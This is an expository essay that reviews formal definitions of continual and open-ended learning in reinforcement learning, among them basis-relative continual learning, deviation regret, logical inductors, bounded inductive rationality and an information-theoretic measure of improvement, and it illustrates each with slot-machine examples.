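Abel and colleagues define continual reinforcement learning by whether an agent ever stops searching, which depends on the chosen basis of simpler agents, Λ_B. A learning rule σ selects a member of the basis after each history, and the learner acts as that member would, so λ(h) = σ(h)(h). For a neural network, the basis could contain one agent for every possible setting of its weights. The learning rule would then be gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights to reduce errors.

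A learner has stopped searching if, from some point on, it acts exactly like one member of the basis. It is a continual learning agent only if no possible history leads it to stop searching, so an agent that settles in even one run in a million doesn't qualify. An agent whose weights change by smaller and smaller amounts, but never stop changing, can qualify even after the changes have become too small to matter. Abel and colleagues mention a variant that avoids this by counting an agent as settled once it is close enough to a member of the basis.

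A problem is defined as one of continual reinforcement learning if every agent in Λ*, the set of the best available agents, is a continual learning agent. No member of the basis can therefore be optimal, since each has settled from the start.

Suppose a slot machine pays 1 for pulling the left arm on odd-numbered pulls and the right arm on even-numbered pulls, and nothing otherwise. Let performance be the long-run average reward, and let the basis contain "always pull left" and "always pull right". Each of these earns 0.5 per pull, while alternating earns 1. Any agent that might settle on one arm performs below the maximum, so the best agents all keep switching, and this is a continual reinforcement learning problem. If we add "alternate, starting with left" to the basis, the problem is no longer continual, because a best agent can choose that member at the start and keep it.

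Abel and colleagues acknowledge that their definition depends on the choice of basis. They conjecture that any definition of continual learning needs some arbitrary point of reference, and they argue that the choice is less arbitrary in practice because memory, computing power and the available algorithms limit what designers can build. The second argument is persuasive for a particular neural network trained in a particular way. But it makes continual learning depend partly on how a designer divides an agent into a fixed part and a part that changes.

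### When there is no best agent

The definition also applies only if a best agent exists. Suppose the basis for the slot machine with infinitely many arms, where arm k pays 1 − 1/k, contains "always pull arm k" for every k. If performance is the long-run average payout, an agent that pulls arms 1, 2, 3 and so on in order scores 1, the maximum. Any agent that might settle on an arm scores less than 1. The best agents therefore never settle on an arm, and the one that pulls the arms in order also earns more on each pull than on the last.

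If we measure performance by the discounted sum with γ = 0.9 instead, there is no best agent, because an agent that starts on arm k could always have started on a higher arm. Since the set Λ* is empty, no best agent can violate the definition's condition, and the problem, taken literally, counts as continual reinforcement learning. But an agent loses almost nothing by settling on one arm. If it pulls arm one million forever, its discounted sum is only 0.00001 below the supremum of 10. We could exclude such problems by requiring a best agent to exist, but then we couldn't use the definition to decide whether learning should continue in them.

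### Why endless learning need not be improvement

A best agent can keep learning forever without improving. On the machine whose paying arm alternates, the agent that alternates in step with it earns 1 on every pull. Relative to the two-member basis, this agent never stops learning, yet its minimal size is always 2, so its behaviour has converged from the start. Showing that an agent improves requires comparing its performance at different times, which neither definition does.

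The two definitions help answer whether an agent with finitely many states can improve forever. With N internal states and a fixed ranking of them, an agent can make at most N − 1 improvements. If distortion is zero from some step on, performance depends only on the internal state, so it can take at most N values and cannot keep rising. An agent whose performance rises at every step must therefore do better on a later visit to some state than on an earlier one. The agent is the same on both visits, so the environment must have changed.

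The change may have nothing to do with the agent, as when a slot machine's owner raises the payouts. But the agent may also have altered its surroundings in a useful way. No agent with finitely many states can always tell from memory whether the lamp has flashed red and blue equally often, but with an unlimited supply of paper, a few states are enough. The agent makes a mark for each red flash and crosses one out for each blue flash, then checks whether the marks and blue flashes came out even. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, works similarly, with a finite set of control states and an unlimited tape.

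So the answer depends on whether we count the paper as part of the environment or part of the agent. If it is part of the environment, a bounded agent can keep improving by storing what it learns there. If it is part of the agent, the agent grows without limit and is not bounded. Without external storage, an agent of fixed size can improve only up to a limit. In the digit game, it can remember only finitely many entries. On the machine with infinitely many arms, it has fixed odds of pulling each arm in each of its N states, so each state has an expected payment below 1. The agent's expected payment can never exceed the highest of these N values.

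The agent's own capacity may also change. *Toward Agents That Reason About Their Computation* (2025) points out that a long-lived agent may gain access to more and cheaper computing power. Each upgrade could raise the limit on how far the agent can improve, but the improvement would be endless only if there were infinitely many upgrades.

### A world bigger than the agent

Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton gave the big world hypothesis its name in 2024. If the world is too complex for an agent to store a solution that works everywhere, the agent should keep adapting its limited memory to its current situation. Researchers call this tracking. A taxi driver who can remember only one district at a time has to relearn the streets whenever she moves to another. She will never stop learning, but after 30 years she may know her current district no better than she would have after three.

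An older argument is that an agent must be smaller than its world. According to *Embedded World-Models* (2018), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an agent that is part of its environment can't straightforwardly hold an exact model of it, because the model would have to include the agent in full detail. This limits what the agent can know but doesn't show that learning will always be worthwhile. A thermostat is also far smaller than the world, and it can do its job for decades without learning.

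Researchers have tried to build simulated environments in which an agent should never stop learning. *The Need for a Big World Simulator* (Kumar et al., 2024) proposed two requirements for environments that would reproduce the demands of continual learning on a small scale. As *The World Is Bigger!* (Lewandowski, Ramesh et al., 2025) describes these requirements, the agent's finite capacity must limit it, and an agent that stops learning must do worse than it could have.

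A simple way to make the world bigger than the agent is to cap the agent's memory or computing power. Lewandowski and colleagues object that such caps are arbitrary and limit the benefits of making agents larger. They instead place the agent inside its environment. One suitable environment is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its current colour and those of its eight neighbours. The grid can simulate any computer, so a finite patch of it can act as an agent, which is always smaller than the whole grid and gets its observations from the surrounding cells.

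Lewandowski and colleagues then define a goal for such an agent, which they call interactivity. Let K(x) be the length of the shortest program that outputs x, and K(x | y) the length of the shortest program that outputs x when given y. Interactivity over the next T steps is

K(future) − K(future | past),

where "past" and "future" are records of the agent's observations and actions. An agent that repeats one action has low interactivity because its future is simple. An agent that chooses by tossing a coin also has low interactivity, because its past doesn't help to predict its future. High interactivity requires behaviour that is complex but predictable from experience.

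The paper argues that an agent's capacity puts an upper limit on its interactivity. This is plausible when the agent generates its own experience, but the definition of interactivity also counts observations. If the environment repeats a long, patternless signal forever, a single-state agent that copies the signal can have high interactivity with hardly any capacity.

No program can compute K in general, so Lewandowski and colleagues use prediction errors instead. They freeze one copy of the agent's predictor and let another copy keep learning, then add up each copy's squared errors over the next T steps. The agent's score is the frozen copy's total minus the learning copy's, so totals of 8 and 3 give a score of 5. They prove that an agent trying to maximise this score is limited by its capacity and performs suboptimally if it stops learning.

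The proof that the agent must keep learning has two cases. If the predictor stops changing, the two copies are identical, so the score is zero. If only the policy stops changing, the predictor may learn the agent's fixed behaviour and then have nothing left to learn. This is unsurprising, because the score measures how much learning reduces prediction errors. The theorem does not show that an agent with another goal would lose by stopping. For example, a player who knows that the right arm pays more and always will has no reason to keep learning.

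Lewandowski and colleagues trained agents that observed only their own actions. To score well, an agent had to act in ways that the frozen predictor could not predict but the learning one could. Agents whose policy was a deep network of linear layers did this by producing wave-like patterns that kept changing. The score collapsed when the networks used ReLU units, a standard nonlinear component. Adding layers to the linear networks raised the score considerably, while widening them helped only slightly. Lewandowski and colleagues caution that instability in their training method may partly explain why the nonlinear networks failed.

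The successful agents kept changing to sustain their score, but an agent of fixed size cannot raise its score forever because its capacity is limited. Lewandowski and colleagues speculate that an agent able to sustain a given level of interactivity also has the capacity to learn any behaviour of equal or lower interactivity, including behaviour that maximises reward. If so, rising interactivity would indicate growing ability without reference to an optimum. They do not test this, and the wave patterns are very different from any practical skill.

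### Learning after deployment

Behdin and colleagues apply the big world hypothesis to systems in practical use. They use the term "measurable deployment" for cases where a system cannot find an optimal policy with its available resources but still receives a reward signal in use. They argue that such a system should keep learning because the world it faces keeps changing. The system's own actions can change it, as when a recommendation system alters its users' tastes. Outside conditions also shift, owners revise their goals, and situations arise that training did not cover.

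One of Behdin and colleagues' examples is the ride-hailing company Lyft, which in 2021 introduced a system that matched drivers with passengers and kept learning from the results. Lyft's engineers tested the system by switching back and forth between policies in live use, and the company reported millions of additional rides a year and more than 30 million dollars in extra annual revenue. These figures are good evidence that the new system was better than the old one, but not that it kept improving. In Behdin and colleagues' simulation of a pendulum whose joint gradually rusts, a continual learner does better than a frozen policy because it maintains its performance while the frozen policy eventually fails.

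They also generalise too quickly from the best agents to the agents that engineers can build. Suppose a slot machine has two arms, one paying 0.6 per pull and the other 0.4, and the payoffs swap every n pulls. An agent that always pulls the same arm averages 0.5 in the long run. A learning agent favours one arm but uses one pull in ten to test the other, and always needs 100 pulls to notice a swap. It earns 0.58 per pull when it favours the better arm and 0.42 when it favours the worse one, so its average is 0.58 − 16/n if n is at least 100.

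| Time between swaps | Frozen agent | Learning agent |
|---|---|---|
| 150 pulls | 0.5 | 0.473 |
| 200 pulls | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 pulls | 0.5 | 0.564 |
| No swaps, starting on the better arm | 0.6 | 0.58 |

If the arms keep swapping, the best possible agents never stop switching. But this learner does worse than the frozen agent if the swaps come too quickly for it to follow, or if the owner retires the machine before the first swap. Whether a system should keep learning depends on how fast its world changes, how fast it can adapt and how long it will be in use. Behdin and colleagues cite a 2007 study by Sutton and others in which tracking beat convergence even in an unchanging environment, because the observations did not fully reveal its state. Even then, the learner has to gain more from adapting than it loses.

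Behdin and colleagues consider the objection that companies already adapt their systems by retraining them periodically. They accept that such retraining can be a legitimate learning rule, but complain that people usually decide when and how to apply it. Whether the agent has stopped learning again depends on where we draw its boundary. If engineers replace a frozen program every month, the program itself has stopped learning, but an agent that includes the engineers is still learning.

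Another objection is that developers can test a fixed policy thoroughly before releasing it. Behdin and colleagues reply that as the world changes, a fixed policy will degrade or need human intervention, and that both carry risks. Tests of a fixed policy do go out of date, but tests of a learning system also go out of date because the system itself changes. Behdin and colleagues recommend continuous monitoring and a fallback policy in case the learner behaves unexpectedly. For this to work, someone has to notice when the learner has become worse than the fallback. A drop in reward doesn't establish that, since the fallback might have earned even less under the new conditions.

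## Judging an agent against changes it could have made

When an agent's reward falls, either the agent has become worse or its circumstances have become harder. One way to tell which is to work out what the agent would have earned in the same circumstances if it had acted differently. This requires a list of alternatives, but not an account of the best possible performance.

Dustin Morrill and colleagues apply this idea to repeated games in *Hindsight and Sequential Rationality of Correlated Play* (2020). They call a player rational in hindsight, relative to a list of changes, if none of those changes would have raised its average payoff over the rounds played so far. Bowling and Elelimy proposed the same standard for agents that never stop learning, and also called it hindsight rationality in their first preprint. In the journal version, written with David Szepesvari and Martha White, they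 call the measure deviation regret and add two theorems, an experiment and worked examples.

### Worlds and deviations

Players of a repeated game start every round from the same position, but most agents outside games never get to start again. Bowling and Elelimy point out that their own reader can't go back to the moment before reading their words. They therefore model the agent's environment as a history process, in which the next observation may depend on all past actions and observations. The sets of possible actions and observations are finite, but the environment doesn't have to be a Markov decision process, and the agent may be unable to undo its actions.

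After any history h, whatever can happen next is itself an environment, defined by e_h(h′, a) = e(hh′, a), where h′ is what has happened since h and a is the latest action. Bowling and Elelimy call this environment a world, and each step takes the agent into a new one. A slot machine whose right arm will start paying in ten pulls is a different world from one whose right arm will start paying in nine.

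The agent sorts histories into finitely many states, and its learning rule σ picks a policy over these states at each step. A deviation φ is a function that turns each policy into a policy. For example, it could swap left and right, or add a small amount to one weight of a neural network. The agent keeps learning as before, but follows φ(π) whenever σ picks π. An external deviation replaces every policy with the same one, such as "always pull left".

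The deviation regret after T steps is

ρ_T(φ, λ, e) = (1/T) Σ_{t=1}^{T} (E[G_t | φ(σ), h_{t−1}] − E[G_t | σ, h_{t−1}]),

where G_t = R_t + γR_{t+1} + ... + γ^{m−1}R_{t+m−1}.

G_t is the discounted reward over the next m steps, with m large enough to make γ^m negligible. The first expectation is what the agent would earn over those steps if it applied the deviation from step t onwards, and the second is what it would earn by carrying on as it is. Both start from h_{t−1}, the history the agent really had. The regret is the average of these differences over the T worlds. Discounting starts afresh in each world, so a world that the agent meets late counts for as much as an early one. (The sum in the preprint runs one step longer.)

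The standard is that the regret ρ_T approaches zero as T grows, in any environment and for every deviation in a chosen class Φ. This is more sensibly read as requiring that regret not stay above zero, because an agent that beats a deviation by a lasting margin has negative regret and would fail the literal standard. If Φ contains all the external deviations, an agent that settles permanently on one policy fails, because in some environments another fixed policy later becomes better. The standard therefore requires endless learning without referring to a best agent.

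### How the comparison sets the standard

Suppose a slot machine has two arms and is played for 1,000 rounds. The left arm pays 1 per pull in the first 500 rounds and nothing afterwards, while the right arm pays 1 per pull only in the last 500. An agent starts on the left arm and takes 50 rounds to notice the change before switching, so it earns 500 + 0 + 450 = 950. With a horizon of one step, its total regret is what the alternative would have earned minus 950.

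| Alternative | Its earnings | The agent's regret |
|---|---|---|
| Always pull the same arm, left or right | 500 | −450 |
| Swap left and right in every round | 50 | −900 |
| Best sequence with one switch | 1,000 | 50 |

Regret against the best fixed policy is called external regret, and regret against the best sequence with a limited number of switches is called shifting regret. The agent behaves the same way in every row, but it looks excellent compared with fixed arms and slightly slow compared with sequences that switch once. Adding alternatives to the comparator class can never lower the standard, because the best member of a set is at least as good as the best member of any subset. A theorist can therefore raise the standard step by step without knowing what the best agent would do.

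If the agent has only one state, the sequence "left until round 500, then right" is not a deviation, because a deviation depends on the agent's current policy and not on the round number. But if the agent's state includes the round number, that sequence is a single policy, so switching to it is an external deviation. Adding the round number to an agent's state therefore makes the agent more capable and also raises the standard it is judged against.

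The class can also be too large. Suppose a fair coin decides in each of 1,000 rounds which arm pays 1. Every agent earns 500 on average, and the better fixed arm in hindsight earns about 513. The best possible sequence of choices earns 1,000 because it picks the paying arm in every round. Regret against that sequence averages 500 for every agent, so it does not measure skill.

Even allowing one extra switch at a time can set too high a standard in the long run, depending on how often the agent's world changes. If the paying arm changed every 500 rounds forever, an agent that needed 50 rounds to notice would lose an average of 0.1 per round against the sequence that switches on time, and this average would never vanish. If the changes instead came at rounds 500, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and so on, the same agent would have met 11 of them after a million rounds and lost only 550 in total, or 0.00055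 per round, and this average would keep shrinking toward zero.

### Objections to deviation regret

In the preprint, Bowling and Elelimy briefly argue that an agent can estimate its regret by reweighting its own experience, as theorists do for bandits, even though it sees only the results of what it did. The journal version includes a proof. If an agent pulls the left arm with probability 0.9 and the right arm with probability 0.1, it can estimate what "always pull right" would have earned by counting each reward from the right arm ten times and ignoring the left arm. In 1,000 pulls, it will have about 100 rewards from the right arm, from which it can estimate the total of the 1,000 it would have received.

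Over several steps, these weights multiply. Bowling and Elelimy prove that if the agent takes every action with at least some fixed probability c > 0 at every step, the estimate converges to the true regret as experience grows. But with c = 0.1 and a horizon of ten steps, a single stretch of experience can have a weight of ten billion, so the estimate may be wildly inaccurate for any run of realistic length. Their printed pseudocode also subtracts in the wrong order, so anyone who uses it has to flip the sign.

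The condition also conflicts with the standard. If a slot machine's left arm pays 0.4 on average and its right arm pays 0.6, an agent that gives the left arm at least a tenth of its pulls will always average at least 0.02 less per pull than the policy "always pull right". The agent can estimate its regret but can't bring it to zero unless every policy in the class explores as much as it does.

The journal version applies the measure to Swimmer, a simulated swimming task that normally restarts. Bowling and Elelimy removed the restarts and trained ten agents for 50 million steps with PPO, a widely used learning algorithm. All ten learned for a while, but by about 20 million steps they were no longer learning successfully. A falling reward could have shown this, but not whether the agents could have done better. To test that, the researchers used saved copies of each agent's own network as deviations.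 After the agents failed, the best of these copies would almost always have earned more reward from the same point, so neither the task nor the size of the network explains the failure.

Another objection is that a deviation would have led the agent into different situations. Policy regret accounts for this by comparing what the agent earned with what the alternative would have earned if the agent had followed it from the start. Deviation regret instead follows the alternative for m steps from each point the agent actually reached, then returns to the agent's own history for the next comparison.

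Bowling and Elelimy defend this choice with an example. An agent starts in a room where staying gives a reward of 2 per step. Staying in the other room gives 1 per step, and changing rooms gives −10. With γ = 1/2, staying in the first room forever is worth 4, and staying in the second is worth 2. An agent that explores will eventually enter the second room, where going back is worth only −10 + 4/2 = −8, so it should stay. Policy regret still compares this agent with one that never left the first room. Deviation regret is zero if the agent stays, because it compares the agent with what it can still do.

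This is a reasonable answer to what the agent should do now, but it doesn't show whether leaving the first room was a mistake. The verdict also depends on the discount factor, because going back is worthwhile only when γ exceeds 11/12. At γ = 0.95, for instance, staying is worth 20 and going back is worth 28, so an agent that stays in the second room has positive deviation regret.

The third objection is that deviation regret doesn't rank agents. In another example, an agent must first choose between two doors without knowing what is behind them. One leads to rock, paper, scissors against an opponent who always chooses rock, and the other leads to Go against a strong opponent. An agent that happens to choose the first door will earn more than an excellent learner that chooses the second. Bowling and Elelimy argue that ranking the two by reward mostly measures luck in that first choice. But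 they call the objection fair, since regrets from different worlds aren't comparable either. They expect at most a partial order, and they accept that public rankings of agents may still have to use expected reward.

This reply concedes the most, because judging whether an agent has improved also means ranking its later self against its earlier one. Suppose an agent wanders from the Go room into the other room and learns to choose paper. Its regret in the new worlds soon falls to zero, although it plays Go no better. Deviation regret can show that an agent is well adapted to its present situation, but a fall in regret doesn't establish that the agent has improved. The comparison works only when both selves would meet the same worlds, as on a slot machine whose payout odds don't depend on the agent's past actions.

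The journal version adds that agents might get stuck where they can't learn anything. Bowling and Elelimy suggest lengthening the horizon slowly, so that the agent eventually regrets not leaving. If no deviation offers a way out, they hold that the agent is doing as well as it can. An agent that has permanently jammed its slot machine therefore has no regret, and it also counts as asymptotically optimal.

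### Beliefs that no trader can exploit

Researchers in agent foundations, the study of idealised mathematical models of agents, have defined good reasoning in a similar way. Ordinary probability theory requires a reasoner to be certain of every logical truth, including theorems that nobody has proved. A reasoner without this certainty can lose money to any bookmaker who knows a theorem she doesn't. *Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, allows the reasoner to lose bets, but requires that no efficient betting strategy can win unlimited amounts from her at limited risk.

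The criterion treats probabilities as prices. On each day n, a market assigns every mathematical statement a price between $0 and $1, and a deductive process adds to a finite list of proven statements. A share in a statement is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. A trader is a strategy for buying and selling shares at the day's prices. It is efficiently computable if a program can produce its strategy for day n in time that grows no faster than some power of n.

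A trader's holdings on day n have one plausible value for each assignment of truth values that makes every statement proven so far true and follows the rules of propositional logic (for example, "A and B" is true exactly when both parts are). A trader exploits the market if the plausible values of its holdings, taken over all days, have a lower bound but no upper bound. A market is a logical inductor if no efficiently computable trader exploits it.

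Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 10, the trader's holdings reach their lowest plausible value, −$4.50, on day 9. From day 10, each share is certainly worth 50 cents more than it cost. The trader is $500 ahead by day 1,000 and its gains have no limit, so this market is not a logical inductor.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a program can compute a logical inductor for any deductive process. Given a single trader, they find prices at which it can gain at most 2^(−n) dollars on day n, whatever turns out to be true, so its total gain stays below 1 dollar. They then combine all the efficient traders, with limits on their budgets, into one large trader and choose prices that limit its gains in the same way.

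The proof needs each trader's orders to change continuously with the prices. Otherwise, a trader could profit at every price from a statement such as "this statement's price today is below 50 cents" by buying it below 50 cents, when it is true, and selling it at or above 50 cents, when it is false. A continuous trader that buys at low prices and sells at high ones must do neither at some price in between.

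The criterion doesn't refer to the correct probabilities, but it leads to good ones. For example, a slow program might always output 0, 1 or 2, although nobody can prove this in general. For each n, one can prove the statement that the nth output is 0, 1 or 2 by running the program, but this may take far longer than n days. Garrabrant and colleagues show that the price of the nth statement on day n still approaches $1. If it fell below 90 cents infinitely often, a trader could repeatedly buy a share, wait for the proof and collect the profit.

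The choice of rivals is again up to the theorist. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account of the same theory, notes that the restriction to polynomial time is not crucial. The post *logical inductors contain logical inductors over other complexity classes* gives a theorem that if we look at an ordinary logical inductor only on certain days, spaced further and further apart, the resulting market also withstands traders that use exponential time. So requiring an agent to withstand a larger class of rivals partly amounts to requiring the same learning in fewer steps.

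### Hypotheses that keep their promises

A theory of choice also has to deal with options the agent didn't take. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) leaves the rewards of those options undefined, partly because of cases in which the environment predicts the agent. Suppose option A always pays 0.5, while option B pays 1 if the agent's program chooses A and 0 if it chooses B. An agent that always chooses A earns 0.5 per round, the most it can get, but its regret against B is also 0.5, since B would seemingly have paid 1 each time. If the agent alternates, it earns an average of 0.25 per round, while each fixed option would have averaged 0.5, so its regret falls to 0.25. This is the lowest regret a deterministic agent can achieve, but the agent earns half as much as it would by always choosing A.

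Tossing a coin that the environment can't predict removes this difficulty but not the general problem. In another example, the first option pays 1/4 + p/2, where p is the agent's probability of choosing it, and the second pays p/4 more than the first. An agent that always takes the first option earns 3/4 and has a regret of 1/4. An agent that always takes the second earns only 1/4 but has no regret. Oesterheld and colleagues think a standard of rationality shouldn't require the agent to minimise its reward. A defender of regret can answer that the second option pays at least as much as the first, whatever the prediction. This is a version of Newcomb's problem, which philosophers have disputed since Robert Nozick published it in 1969.

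The alternative criterion uses promises. In each round, the agent chooses an option and estimates the reward it will get, a number between 0 and 1. A hypothesis also recommends an option and promises a reward. Relative to a given list of hypotheses, an agent is a boundedly rational inductive agent if it meets two conditions:

1. It does not overestimate. For every ε > 0, its average estimate eventually stays no more than ε above its average reward.
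2. It covers every hypothesis on the list. Either the hypothesis promises more than the agent's estimate only finitely often, or the agent has tested it and found it wanting. A test is a round in which the agent chooses what the hypothesis recommends. The hypothesis's record is the sum, over its tests, of the reward minus the promise. Over the rounds in which the hypothesis promises more than the agent's estimate, this record must fall towards minus infinity.

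Suppose a machine's left arm always gives a reward of 0.4 and its right arm always gives 0.6. An agent that always pulls left and estimates 0.4 meets the first condition. But the hypothesis "pull right and get 0.6" promises more in every round, and its record stays at 0 however often the agent tests it. The agent can therefore reject it only finitely often, so its estimates must eventually be at least 0.6. By the first condition, its average reward must then approach 0.6, so it must pull right in almost all rounds. If a hypothesis promises 0.9 for the left arm, its record falls by 0.5 with each test. The agent can reject it by testing it in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, which barely lowers the agent's average reward.

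The same reasoning shows that the agent learns to choose A when option B depends on its program. It also shows that if the agent can't predict distant binary digits of π better than chance, it learns to prefer a sure 0.6 to a bet that pays 1 when such a digit is 1.

An agent has to do slightly more computing than the hypotheses it covers. If it were no more complex than they are, one hypothesis could compute the agent's choice, recommend a different option and promise a reward of 1, and the agent would never test it. A larger list of hypotheses therefore always requires a more powerful agent, so this family has no final standard either. The criterion also counts only the reward in the current round, so an agent gets no credit for practising without reward now to get more reward later. Deviation regret, by contrast, counts the effects of a choice over the next m steps.

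### What the criteria leave open before the limit

Like asymptotic optimality, these criteria don't determine what an agent does at any particular time. A logical inductor's prices could be random for the first million days, because a trader can win only a finite amount in that time. The criterion also allows a trader's total winnings to be any finite amount, however large.

Garrabrant and colleagues also show that no program can work out in general how long the prices take to converge. If a program could, for each statement, name a day from which the price stays within 0.1 of its final value, we could compute the price on that day and answer "true" if it was above 0.5 and "false" otherwise. This would give the right answer for every statement of arithmetic that can be proved or disproved, which logicians have shown no program can do.

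Oesterheld and colleagues also acknowledge that their agents only have to behave well in the limit and need not bet sensibly on digits of π from the start. They say we could not have a theory of how best to use, for example, ten hours of computing time on an arbitrary problem. Even in the limit, some outcomes remain undetermined. If mutual cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma gives each player 0.6 and mutual defection gives each 0.2, one pair of these agents can settle close to 0.6 each and another pair close to 0.21.

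The way Oesterheld and colleagues build such an agent shows how much its early behaviour can vary. In each round, the hypotheses take part in an auction. Each bids its promise or its current wealth, whichever is lower. The highest bidder chooses the action, pays its bid and receives the reward. Every hypothesis also gets an allowance each round. Each hypothesis's allowances must add up to infinity over time, but the total per round across all hypotheses must shrink to zero on average.

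On the machine that pays 0.4 and 0.6, suppose the first hypothesis on the list is "pull left and get 0.4", the tenth is "pull right and get 0.6", and the rest promise nothing. If hypothesis i receives 1/(n·i²) in round n, the tenth needs about 130 quadrillion rounds to save the 0.4 it needs to outbid the first. If it receives 1/(√n·i²) instead, it needs about 430. The faster agent has a weaker guarantee on its estimates. Over the first 1,000 rounds, they may exceed its rewards by up to about 0.10 on average, compared with 0.012 for the slower agent. Both agents satisfy the criterion, so it does not distinguish an agent that learns the better arm within a few hundred rounds from one that never learns it in practice.

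## Measuring improvement by the information it requires

An agent can keep earning more reward without learning anything. For example, if it already knows that arm k of a slot machine gives a reward of 1 − 1/k, it can earn more on each pull by going through the arms in order. Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, therefore measure a level of reward by how much an agent must know about its environment to earn it. Learning is open-ended, in their sense, if the agent's reward keeps reaching levels that require more knowledge, at a rate that doesn't fade. They argue that an agent can pass an earlier test of open-endedness, which is to produce new and learnable things forever, without getting better at anything.

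### From mutual information to the bit-equivalent

Entropy measures uncertainty. A quantity that takes its possible values with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on has entropy −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, and a fair coin has an entropy of log 2, or 0.69 nats, which is the same as one bit. Let θ stand for the unknown facts about the environment and A for an action. Their mutual information is

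I(θ; A) = H(A) − H(A | θ),

where H(A) is the entropy of the action and H(A | θ) is the entropy that remains, on average, for someone who knows θ. If the agent chooses its action by tossing a coin, knowing θ doesn't help anyone predict the action, so the mutual information is zero.

The bit-equivalent of a reward level ρ is

B_ρ = inf {I(θ; A) : E[r(A)] ≥ ρ},

where r(A) is the mean reward of action A in the environment that θ describes. We can picture an informant who knows θ and gives the agent a hint before it acts. The bit-equivalent is the least she has to reveal, on average, for the agent to earn ρ in expectation.

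Suppose one arm of a slot machine pays 0.6 on average and the other 0.4, and each is equally likely to be the better one. Guessing earns 0.5 on average, so the bit-equivalent of 0.5 is zero. To earn 0.6, the agent has to know which arm is better, and that takes 0.69 nats of information. If the informant names the right arm only 90% of the time, the agent earns 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.58, and her hint carries 0.37 nats. The first 80% of the possible gain over guessing requires a little more than half of the information.

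The average bit-equivalent of an agent over T steps is

B̄_T = (1/T) Σ B_{E[R_t]}, summed over t = 1, ..., T,

where E[R_t] is its expected reward at step t, averaged over everything θ might be. Zhu and Van Roy call an environment open-ended if some agent's average grows at least in proportion to T, so that B̄_T ≥ cT for some positive c and all large T. This is close to the earlier definition of endless improvement as a rise at a rate that does not vanish, but with nats in place of reward. The reward can still fall at some steps.

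### Why familiar bandits are not open-ended

Naming one of n arms takes at most log n nats, so an agent's average bit-equivalent on an n-armed machine cannot exceed log n. This limit can be too high to matter in practice. Arumugam and colleagues suggest that it may always be possible to improve a language model's answer to a prompt. If an answer has 1,000 words from a vocabulary of 100,000, the limit is about 11,500 nats, and a system could keep improving for a very long time before reaching it.

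For other bandits, Zhu and Van Roy use the information gain, I(θ; H_T), which is the amount of information the agent's history up to step T contains about θ. The agent bases its actions on its history, so an action cannot contain more information about θ than the history does. The average bit-equivalent therefore never exceeds the information gain.

In a linear bandit, an action is a list of d numbers, and its mean reward is the sum of these numbers, each multiplied by its own unknown weight. With normally distributed noise and actions of limited size, the information gain from T pulls grows only in proportion to d log T. The agent keeps measuring the same d weights, and learning them to one more decimal place takes about a hundred times as many measurements. Standard models in which the reward is a smooth random function have infinitely many weights, but the variances of these weights add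 up to a finite number. All but finitely many of the weights therefore have little effect on the reward, and the information gain per pull still shrinks to zero.

Gaining a lot of information is not enough either. Suppose a machine has two arms, each with a fixed payment drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. A single pull reveals every decimal place of one payment, which is an infinite amount of information, but choosing between the arms never takes more than 0.69 nats.

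If there are infinitely many arms with independent means, an agent has tried at most T of them after T pulls. The untried arms all look alike, so we can number the arms in the order in which the agent tries them. An informant who named the best of the first T arms would let the agent earn at least as much as it has earned on any pull so far. Naming that arm takes at most log T nats.

| Bandit | Most the average can be after 1,000 pulls | After 1,000,000 pulls |
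|---|---|---|
| Two arms | 0.69 nats | 0.69 nats |
| Infinitely many independent arms | 6.9 nats | 13.8 nats |
| Linear, ten independent weights, all variances 1 | 35 nats | 70 nats |

### The insatiable linear bandit

Zhu and Van Roy's example of an open-ended environment works like an infinite row of switches. At each step, the agent turns on any finite number of them and receives the sum of their values, plus random noise. The values are drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean −1 and variance 1, so the sum of their variances is infinite.

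An unknown switch loses 1 on average, so an agent that knows nothing should leave them all off and earn zero. About 16% of the switches have positive values. An agent that knows the value θᵢ of a switch turns it on only if the value is positive, so it gains

E[max(θᵢ, 0)] = φ(1) − Φ(−1) ≈ 0.242 − 0.159 = 0.083

on average, where φ and Φ are the density and distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The choice between on and off, with probabilities of 0.159 and 0.841, has an entropy of about 0.44 nats. An informant can therefore help the agent to earn ρ by giving it the right settings for ρ/0.083 switches, rounded up. This shows that

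B_ρ ≤ 0.44 × (ρ/0.083 + 1), or about 5.25ρ + 0.44.

For a reward of 10, she would have to give the settings of 121 switches, which takes 53 nats.

Zhu and Van Roy also prove that B_ρ is at least 2ρ. Without any information, an agent that turns on x switches on average has an average reward of −x. A hint of I nats can raise that reward by at most √(2xI), to √(2xI) − x. This bound is highest at x = I/2, where it equals I/2, so an average reward of 10 requires at least 20 nats.

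This lower bound is the exact value. Suppose the informant turns on a switch of value θᵢ with probability min(1, q·exp(2θᵢ)), where q is tiny. The switches she turns on then have an average value of about 1 instead of −1, and each carries about 2 nats of information. As she makes q smaller and uses more switches, the information needed to earn ρ approaches 2ρ nats. An agent that has learned the right settings of 121 switches earns about 10, and its settings carry 53 nats, but the bit-equivalent of its reward is only about 20 nats.

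### Thompson sampling and learning targets

An agent has no informant, so it must gather information by acting. One popular method is Thompson sampling, which William Thompson described in 1933. The agent assigns probabilities to the possible environments and updates them after every reward. On each step, it draws one environment at random according to these probabilities and takes the action that would be best in that environment. On a two-armed machine, its chance of pulling an arm equals the probability it assigns to that arm being the better one, and it explores less as evidence builds up.

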